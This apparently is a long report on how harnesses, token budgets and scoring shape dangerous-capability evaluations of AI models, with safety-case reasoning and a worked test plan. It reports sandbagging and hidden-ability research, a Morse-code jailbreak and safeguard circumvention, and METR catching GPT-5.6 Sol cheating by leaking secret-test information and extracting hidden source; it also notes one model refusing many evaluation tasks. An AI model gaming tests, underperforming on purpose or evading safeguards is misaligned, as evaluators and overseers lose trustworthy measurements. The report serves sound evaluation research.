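McFadyen and colleagues compared using a token budget on one long attempt with dividing it among ten short attempts and counting any success. At the largest budgets, dividing the tokens added less than 3 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on SWE-Bench Pro. It added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers expert questions without tools. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

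### Where extra tokens help

Besides hacking, the June 2026 paper by McFadyen and colleagues covers five other benchmarks. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on these benchmarks in the same ReAct harness with compaction. The table shows the average gain over results at the budgets that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
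|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are consistent with METR's finding that quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

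AISI's July summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the same two software benchmarks. This differs from the table partly because the table starts from the top of the published range, where models had already made most of those gains. The July percentages also appear to be relative increases. The summary gives about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, which is close to the 23% relative increase on FrontierMath, where scores rose 11.7 points to roughly 63%.

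On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model answering a medical question has no such check. However, ten separate attempts did much better than one, by 28 points when the researchers scored answers as pass or fail. So extra computing could still produce a better answer, but someone would have to pick it out of the ten.

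Even this study does not isolate the effect of the budget. The harness let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the runs it told the model whether each answer was correct. Repeated submission added 6 to 17 points to the first answer's score, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Retries and feedback are features of the harness, and a model that could submit only once would have had less use for the extra tokens.

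The scoring was generous as well, since a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. In runs without feedback, scores on most benchmarks fell when the researchers counted only the first or the last answer. The rule is often realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but it is less realistic for medical advice.

### How budgets change time horizons

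AISI found that the length of hacking tasks the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research also found that the length of hacking tasks GPT-5.3 Codex completes 50% of the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate. In May, the longest task in AISI's collection took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI wrote then that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, it got the figure by extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The evidence that the horizon grows substantially with the budget is much stronger than the evidence for its exact length.

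AISI had kept the cap and a simple harness so that it could compare models over time. This approach has a similar weakness to using a standard harness, because a low cap applies equally to every model but holds back the newest ones most. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In its article on the July summary, The Decoder gives the corresponding doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days under the cap. AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months covered a longer period, so it is not the right comparison.

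Researchers disagree about how general this pattern is. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but found little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports no consistent trend in the gain per token. It also reports that performance eventually plateaus for models from every period, although the largest useful budget grows over time. Both sets of results imply that a budget chosen for last year's models may be too small for newer ones.

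Long tasks suffer most from a cap. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each task, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The relation was roughly a power law,

tokens ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0,

though individual tasks varied a great deal. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure for every model, whatever its ability.

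AISI also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This doesn't fit the exponent k. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so with k at most 1, a week-long task should need at most 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Going from thousands to billions is closer to a million-fold increase. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, the relation is more useful as a warning that long tasks need large budgets than as a formula for setting them.

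Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising computing bills. Models may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, or their computing may cost more relative to paying a person for the same job. If k is close to 1, larger jobs explain much of the rise, and long attacks need not become less economical for the attacker.

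### Cost per success

A large budget may reveal an ability that costs too much to use. Irregular therefore proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and works 5% of the time, the average cost of a success is

$10 / 0.05 = $200.

At $10 per attempt and a 30% success rate, each success would cost about $33 on average. That price per attempt is realistic, since AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average with the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Even a 95% failure rate would not deter an attacker who stood to gain thousands of dollars, provided that failed attempts didn't alert the target.

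On difficult tasks, cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Very short attempts almost never succeed, and in many very long ones the model made a fatal error early and kept working. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to get a good estimate of capability without overspending.

That budget can be much too small for a safety test. On AISI's hypothetical line, if each attempt uses its whole budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens at a budget of 2 million per attempt and 167 million at a budget of 50 million. The minimum, about 37 million, comes at a budget of 2.9 million, where the success rate is 8%. An evaluator who stopped there would miss the rise to 30% at 50 million. The minimum comes at a larger budget for a task that always takes a long time, but an average over easy and hard tasks can hide this.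 The number of tokens per success is more useful for judging how many people could afford an attack than for deciding when to stop testing.

### An experiment that would separate the two

To separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the budget, evaluators would have to run the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses, each at several computing budgets, and repeat each combination. The following success rates are invented.

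| | 2 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop without compaction | 5% | 8% |
| Same loop with compaction | 6% | 30% |

The score rises by 25 points when the evaluator both raises the budget and adds compaction (top left to bottom right). The budget accounts for 3 of those points if the evaluator raises it first and 24 if the evaluator adds compaction first, with compaction accounting for the rest. Neither division is more correct, because 21 of the 25 points appear only when the model has both the larger budget and compaction. If real results look like this, no single number describes how much of the gap comes from the budget. If the harnesses instead differ by about the same amount at every budget, evaluators can improve the harness and the budget separately.

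Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) varies the step limit (15, 50 or 100) and the number of past screenshots the agent can see (from 0 to 8), but its runs are far shorter than the attacks that worry evaluators. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compares ways of organising agents. Central coordination improved performance by 81% on tasks that agents could divide, but every team design reduced performance on step-by-step reasoning by 39% to 70%. McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget over a wide range, but in only one harness.

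A useful version for hacking might include four harnesses: the two loops in the table, a developer's harness, and a team of agents like ARTEMIS. Five attempts per harness at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would make 1,420 runs. These would cost about $14,000 per model at AISI's average of $10 per run, though a team of agents might cost more. Evaluators should report dollars as well as tokens, because repeated text is cheaper and harnesses differ in how much of it they send.

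That total is for running every attempt at 50 million tokens and reading off the results at smaller budgets along the way. METR cautions that this is valid only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have. A model told it has 2 million tokens may skip the slow, careful search it would begin with 50 million. The evaluator would therefore need at least some separate runs at the smaller budgets, with the model told its limit.

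Evaluators can reduce the computing that tests require. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart by fitting a statistical model to just 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most when testing for a dangerous ability.

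## Whether a harness test can rule out a dangerous capability

A model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task, even in long runs with a good harness, may still be able to do it. A single success would show that it can, but failures give only a lower bound on its ability, measured with one harness and one budget. The developer will still want to conclude from the failures that the model lacks the ability and release it with lighter safeguards.

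### What a claim of inability assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines one for hacking, in which a developer argues that its model can't make cyberattacks much worse because the model fails tasks that resemble parts of real attacks.

Getting from the failed tasks to that conclusion takes another premise. Let T be the highest success rate the testers obtained, c the capability threshold, and U(t) the highest rate any misuser will obtain by time t after release. The test shows that T is below c. The developer needs U(t) to stay below c, which is true only if

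U(t) − T < c − T.

A harness test can rule out a dangerous capability only if misusers can't improve on the testers' result, T, by enough to cross the threshold, c. If T is just below c, the testers must have tried about as hard as anyone will after release. A success rate that is still rising with the budget when the test stops is a direct warning sign that they haven't.

Goemans and colleagues include this premise as a claim that the testers drew out the model's abilities "to the fullest extent required by the risk model". The standard therefore depends on who might misuse the model, as the choice of harness does. If that is a skilled group, testers should keep revising the prompts, the tools and the fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) until more work brings little improvement. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model must remain incapable throughout its deployment, even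 as it learns or people modify it.

### How much a string of failures proves

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces the dangerous result if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model is acceptably safe. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

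[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failure divides the odds by nine. If q₁ is 0.1% and q₀ is 0.05%, 520 failures only multiply the odds by 0.77. Kaur concludes that failures are almost no evidence of whether a model could produce a rare result under any method.

The formula assumes independent trials, and repeated runs in one harness are not independent. If the harness lacks something the task needs, every run will fail for the same reason. Suppose that, for a model with the ability, there is a chance h that the harness is good enough, and that each attempt in a good enough harness succeeds with probability q. The chance that all n attempts fail is then

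(1 − h) + h(1 − q)ⁿ,

which never falls below 1 − h. Say the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the ability or lacks it, with h at 60% and q at 30%. Ten failures lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 29%. A thousand failures also leave it at 29%. Ten more failures in a second harness would lower it to 15%, if that harness had its own independent 60% chance of being good enough. Real harnesses have many parts in common, so the gain would be smaller, but an evaluator who has already made ten attempts should usually spend the remaining money on a different harness.

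### What changes after release

Users far outnumber testers and have more time. If each of 20 testers has a 1% chance of finding a trick that unlocks an ability, the team has an 18% chance of finding it. If each of 100,000 users has only a 0.01% chance, at least one will almost certainly find it, and may then publish it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a model that consistently provided bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. Some users also have knowledge that testers lack. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government may hold a private collection of software vulnerabilities and could use it to train a model.

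*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate how much a finished model can improve. It reviews techniques such as tool use, better prompts, agent harnesses and fine-tuning, and expresses each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that a model using the technique performs as well as an unaided model trained with five times as much compute. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

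Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many more people could afford these improvements than could afford to train a frontier model. The individual figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their own techniques. A very high gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. For most agent harnesses, Davidson's team could not calculate a gain at all, because no model could do the tasks without a harness. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, so users probably benefit less from adding those techniques today.

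Newer evidence suggests that retraining can change how much a harness improves a model's performance. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares models on machine-learning tasks in a plain chat setting and in a simple coding-agent environment. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 did about equally well in both. The final versions, which had comparable base models but much more training as coding agents, did clearly better in the agent environment. The researchers call this suggestive because it comes from one family of models. But an evaluator who had tested only the preview versions would have concluded that the agent environment didn't matter. Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can train it further in this way.

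Sometimes the developer improves the model between the test and the release. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that some evaluators tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found it very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Epoch AI estimates that it is about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits (working attacks on known software faults), with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Failures by the early version would have been poor evidence that the later one would also fail.

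### Substituting a stronger tester

If the threshold concerns a particular kind of misuser, testers only have to match that kind of misuser. For example, if a team of professionals with more time, money and knowledge than an amateur working alone can't get the model to do the task, the amateur presumably can't either. This is easier to check than a claim about every possible harness, because it only requires comparing the skills and resources of the testers and the misuser. Testers can also use a retrained copy of the model as a stand-in for whatever a misuser might turn the model into.

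OpenAI used both kinds of substitution before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers played an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to train one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking challenges in a command line.

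On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. Overall, the retrained versions were still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High capability threshold in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was also below the threshold. The retrained versions' results are much better evidence of inability than failures by the released model would have been, because few misusers could train a model as well as OpenAI can.

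However, it applies only to the methods of August 2025, and people can keep using the weights indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues found that extra harness work improved hacking performance little, but they studied this only briefly, and before the longer-running harnesses described above existed. No team can anticipate every method that researchers will invent over the following five years.

Testers can stand in for misusers for longer if the model stays on the developer's servers. When someone publishes a better harness, the testers can use it too, so they can repeat the test and remain the stronger side. But they have to repeat it on the system as people are then using it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The reviewers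 found it unclear what tools and accumulated context the deployed system might have. A test of a model that starts each task afresh doesn't cover an agent that has months of its own notes.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known faults in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each fault, the model received the developers' repair and had to build an exploit for the unrepaired version, with V8's defences switched on. Automatic checks recorded how far it got, up to full control of the V8 program.

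Lee and Brumley ran all nine models in a common harness with a limit of 300 turns. A second version of the harness added reminders, such as one to keep going if the model stopped early. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex. The table shows the number of targets, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Harness | Progress inside V8's main barrier | Past the barrier | Full control | Average cost per attempt |
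|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Common | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview | Common, with reminders | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | Common | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Common, with reminders | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Common | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Common, with reminders | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the 41 targets across both versions of the common harness. They report that no other model did so on any target with that harness, but that one did on two targets with a proprietary harness. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, identifies that model as GPT-5.5. The paper had recorded only one such success, in Codex.

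Here the model mattered much more than the harness. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview in the common harness added 18 targets, while moving GPT-5.5 to a proprietary harness added at most two. Lee and Brumley think the weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning, because many of their failed runs still had turns left. That is plausible, but the common harness did not manage the model's context, and they tested the other seven models, which scored zero, only in that harness and not in their developers' own.

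GPT-5.5's two successes in Codex, against none in the common harness, could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that Codex is the better harness. But they prove that GPT-5.5 can do the task. If a developer's threshold is full control of even one such target, GPT-5.5 crosses it, and a test in the common harness alone would have missed this. If the threshold is a quarter of the targets, GPT-5.5 stays below it in every harness tested. A small harness effect can decide the outcome when the threshold is strict and the score is close to it.

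A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare successes in the same harness. If the 41 targets were a random sample of similar faults, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%, at the 95% confidence level. The partial scores were more informative. On one target in the common harness, GPT-5.5 passed every check except the one for full control, which was a good reason to try another harness.

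A lower-scoring harness can still be worth running. Mythos Preview took full control on 16 targets with reminders and 18 without. If the combined total of 21 comes from those same runs, the model succeeded on three targets only with reminders. Some of that gain comes from making six attempts per target instead of three.

### Models with hidden abilities

A model may have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and evaluators can't easily measure how often they miss such abilities. Some researchers therefore hide an ability in a model and test which methods recover it.

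*The Elicitation Game* tested ways to recover hidden abilities in two kinds of model. A password-locked model answers correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly when it doesn't. A "circuit-broken" model has additional training that makes its internal processing differ too when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting without the password recovered the hidden abilities of both, but steering, which alters the model's internal signals directly, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques also seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

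This matters for harness tests because a harness works mostly through prompts and tools, and writing code resembles hacking more than answering multiple-choice questions does. A circuit-broken model could fail even in an excellent harness. Many outside evaluators can reach a model only through its API and can't freely retrain it.

Fine-tuning also has limits. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to unlock an ability, even if they came from a narrower field. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the answers, often worked too but was less reliable. For the most dangerous abilities, evaluators may not have anyone who can produce good demonstrations. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, and the test then overstates what the original model could do. This hardly matters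 for open-weight models, because a misuser could teach them the same thing.

The artificial models may also be too easy a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may reveal their abilities more readily than a model that has its own reasons to underperform. In the worst case, a model recognises the test and behaves exactly as one without the ability would. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a safety case based only on behaviour must therefore assume the model is cooperating. Retraining makes that assumption more believable, but better tools and longer runs do little to support it.

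### Leaving a safety margin

If T is only a lower bound, a developer can act before T reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues recommend this and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. That policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the danger level reached if the model passed half of the tasks. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also advises policymakers to keep conservative margins.

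It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for how it allows for improvements after release, partly because the company didn't state the size of its margin. A single margin in percentage points can't suit every task. Five points would cover most of the harness effects on software repairs, but the gap on ARC-AGI-3 reached 80 points. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers currently set margins in "effective compute" or in months of progress. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend would have exceeded a six-month margin.

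On a benchmark like ExploitBench, a developer could base the margin on partial progress. Suppose the danger level is full control. Among the eight publicly available models tested in the common harness without reminders, a rule that triggers safeguards when a model gets past V8's main barrier on any target would catch only GPT-5.5, which later achieved full control in Codex. A rule that triggers them at the previous stage, progress inside the barrier, would catch GPT-5.5 and four others. This wider margin may restrict those four for no benefit, since nobody has shown that they can take full control, though nobody has tested them in their developers' harnesses either.

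Such restrictions can still be reasonable. Suppose that restricting a model costs 1 unit, and that releasing a dangerous one without protection costs 50. If the restriction prevents the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds

1 / 50 = 2%.

Of the models that only just meet this rule, 49 in 50 would never have become dangerous. Needless restrictions are therefore an expected result of the margin and don't prove that it was too wide. They do burden real users, however. OpenAI accepted limits on early access to GPT-5.6 under a government process, but objected that such limits keep the best tools from businesses and people who defend computer networks. A developer can sometimes narrow the margin by doing more work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) states that less conservative assumptions in its own argument would require more study of the threats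 and more testing.

### Retesting when harnesses improve

Retesting lets a developer start with a smaller margin, because it can react when U(t) rises. Sensible triggers for a retest include a major new version of its harness, a better way to manage context, further training of the model, and a sudden jump in scores on public agent leaderboards. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching these leaderboards but caution that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. Retesting at fixed intervals as well would partly guard against missing those improvements.

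The computing can be cheap. At the average costs in the table, three attempts at all 41 ExploitBench targets cost about $1,200 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and about $25,000 for Mythos Preview in the common harness. Staff time probably costs more, since evaluators have to adapt each new harness and examine the failures. They could start by rerunning only the tasks the model nearly solved, then repeat the whole test if it now solves any of them.

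People who misuse the model may still have the better harness for weeks before the retest. The developer must also be willing to act on a bad result. Customers may depend on the model by the time of the retest, and Goemans and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market.

### Safeguards that do not depend on inability

A developer can also assume that the model has the dangerous ability and add safeguards to match. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the smallest and cheapest, as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology, with safeguards adapted to each. Underestimating the models' hacking skill then does less harm, because the safeguards are already in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would at first argue that their models lacked dangerous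 abilities and would rely on other arguments later.

Relying on safeguards requires continuous monitoring and sometimes blocks legitimate work. Security professionals are affected most, since their requests can look just like an attacker's. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic runs a verification programme for these professionals so that it can block other suspicious requests more aggressively. Tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of ability, because a team that fails to get past a safeguard has shown only that its own methods didn't work. AISI did find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards. But the developer can keep watching how people use a model on its servers, and can fix a safeguard after someone breaks it.

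With open weights, the developer loses that control, since users can train the model to stop refusing, as Wallace and colleagues did. Retesting an open model can warn the public, but the developer can't recall the copies. The case for releasing the weights therefore depends heavily on the model being unable to do the dangerous task, even though anyone can keep improving it. A developer that publishes weights needs a wider safety margin than one that keeps them on its servers, because the margin must cover every improvement that a later retest would otherwise have caught.

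## How evaluators can run harness tests before a release

A developer can keep its safety margin small only if its testers have tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. No single harness suits every purpose, so testers need several, and they can save money by starting with the ones they already have. The table sets out a procedure. A step is "established" if at least one leading evaluator has published results from tests that included it. The full sequence is a proposal.

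| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| State the claim, the likely misuser and the threshold | Established |
| Tune the harnesses on development tasks, then score the model on separate ones | Established |
| Run a standard harness, on an earlier model as well as the new one | Established |
| Run the developer's harness as a floor | Established for a few models |
| Build a task-specific harness | Established, but building one only when a score is near the threshold is a proposal |
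| Repeat the runs | Established |
| Raise the budget until scores level off | Established in research, but doing it before every major release is a proposal |
| Read the transcripts | Established |
| Report the full configuration | Recommended, but practice varies |

### From the claim to the choice of harness

How precise a test has to be depends on the claim it is meant to support. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it asked whether OpenAI's models could, within six months, automate AI research or keep themselves running outside human control. METR considered a 50% time horizon of 20 hours too short for either. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and even an aggressive extrapolation reached only 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR could therefore tolerate a large error. If it had measured 12 hours,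 a proportionally wide interval would have extended past 20 hours, and the test could not have shown that the model was below that level.

METR separates development tasks from test tasks. This matters because people who tune a harness on the test tasks can write hints for those tasks into it, perhaps without noticing.

OpenAI asks evaluators to treat Codex as a floor for their effort, but using it doesn't guarantee a higher score. In METR's preliminary runs, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness. A simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's harness. The runs did not cover exactly the same tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working, and that METR's own harness had been through many more revisions than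 the one with compaction. An evaluator who used only the developer's harness could have reported less than half of the horizon METR found. When testing whether a model reaches a capability threshold, evaluators should run both the developer's harness and their own and use the higher valid result.

A task-specific harness takes the most staff time, so it makes sense to build one only when the result could change a decision. Outside assessors are similarly selective when they repeat a developer's tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

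### What the transcripts add

A transcript is the full record of one attempt, including the model's messages, its tool calls and the tools' output. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. In about 30% of one model's attempts, nearly every message was a refusal. The model usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Judged by success rate alone, these attempts would have looked like failures of skill. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

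A harness can easily discard useful information. In the same study, AISI's loop passed earlier messages back to the model but left out its reasoning. The same omission later caused problems for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Two reasoning models also hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high".

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts closely. AISI's staff read a sample by hand, then used keyword searches and a second language model to look for the same problems in the other transcripts. AISI has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

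Evaluators should read successful runs as well as failed ones. When METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised the final model's time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased, because reviewing only failures can raise the score but can't reveal undeserved successes, which would lower it.

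The final report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. That includes:

- the exact model version and its reasoning effort
- the instructions and tools
- how the harness shortens the history and whether it keeps the model's reasoning
- the limits on tokens, turns, memory and network access
- the number of attempts and the scoring rule
- how the evaluator treated refusals and cheating.

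The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a test exactly may also require a nearly identical version of the model, which is often hard to get. If the evaluator has built an effective attack harness, publishing its code could help attackers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the settings and give the code only to the developer and a government institute.

### A worked plan

Suppose a developer will add stronger safeguards if its new model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at a certain kind of network attack. The evaluator has 72 suitable tasks, tunes the harnesses on 12 and scores the model on the other 60. If tokens cost $0.50 per million on average, which is plausible when most of them are text the model has just read, a run that uses its whole budget costs $25 with a budget of 50 million tokens and $100 with 200 million.

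| Stage | Tasks | Harnesses | Attempts per task | Token budget | Runs | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 12 | 3 | 5 | 50 million | 180 | $4,500 |
| Earlier model, standard harness | 60 | 1 | 5 | 50 million | 300 | $7,500 |
| New model, standard and developer's harnesses | 60 | 2 | 5 | 50 million | 600 | $15,000 |
| New model, task-specific harness | 60 | 1 | 5 | 50 million | 300 | $7,500 |
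| New model, best harness, larger budget | 60 | 1 | 3 | 200 million | 180 | $18,000 |
| Total | | | | | 1,560 | $52,500 |

Many runs end early, so the real cost would probably be lower. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, the first four stages would cost $13,800 instead of $34,500.

Now suppose that the new model succeeds in 9% of attempts in the standard harness and 12% in the developer's. (All the results in this example are invented.) If the 300 attempts in the developer's harness were independent, the standard error would be

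√(0.12 × 0.88 / 300) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

But if all five attempts at a task always ended the same way, they would be worth only one, and the standard error would be

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 60) ≈ 4.2 points.

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so it lies between 4 and 8 points. More attempts at the same 60 tasks would do little to reduce the error from the choice of tasks, so an evaluator who wants a more precise estimate should usually write more tasks.

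The evaluator also needs a rule for when to build the third harness. One option is to build it whenever the best score is within 15 points of the threshold, since most of the gaps between harnesses in the coding and science studies were no larger than that. With a threshold of 20%, the evaluator would build it for any score above 5%. If both harnesses had scored below 5%, the evaluator could have stopped without tuning a third, after spending at most $25,500. The rule would still miss gaps as large as those on ARC-AGI-3, so the evaluator should first check that the harness has no obvious defect, such as discarding the model's reasoning.

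Here the model's 12% triggers the rule. In the task-specific harness it succeeds in 51 of 300 attempts, or 17%, and 12 of those successes come between 25 million and 50 million tokens. The success rate is therefore still rising by 4 points per doubling of the token budget, and two more doublings at that rate would bring it to 25%. With a budget of 200 million tokens, the model succeeds in 40 of 180 attempts, or 22%. The developer should treat the threshold as crossed, even though the margin of error extends below 20%, because a better harness could raise the score.

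An evaluator who used only the standard harness would have reported 9%. That result would still have been useful for comparing the new model with the earlier one, which was tested on the same tasks with the same harness and budget.

McFadyen and colleagues' rule for deciding that a curve has flattened is strict at this scale. It allows a rise of about 0.3 points per doubling, but a single success in 300 attempts adds 0.33 points. Roughly speaking, then, the evaluator could say that the curve had flattened only if no attempt succeeded in the last doubling.

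AISI's optstop tool could make some of the repeats unnecessary. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the method behind the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in a representative evaluation with 200 items and ten repeats. The method is more conservative with weak models, where rare successes matter most. This suits a safety test, but an evaluator looking for rare successes should expect it to remove fewer trials.

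### When a stronger score comes from cheating

A model may score higher in one harness because it found a way to cheat, not because the harness drew out more ability. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

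METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count runs in which the model cheated as failures, but this can understate ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is nearly 900 times the lower end.

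METR does not regard any of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and two are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. Cheating had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon rose only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted the cheating runs as successes.

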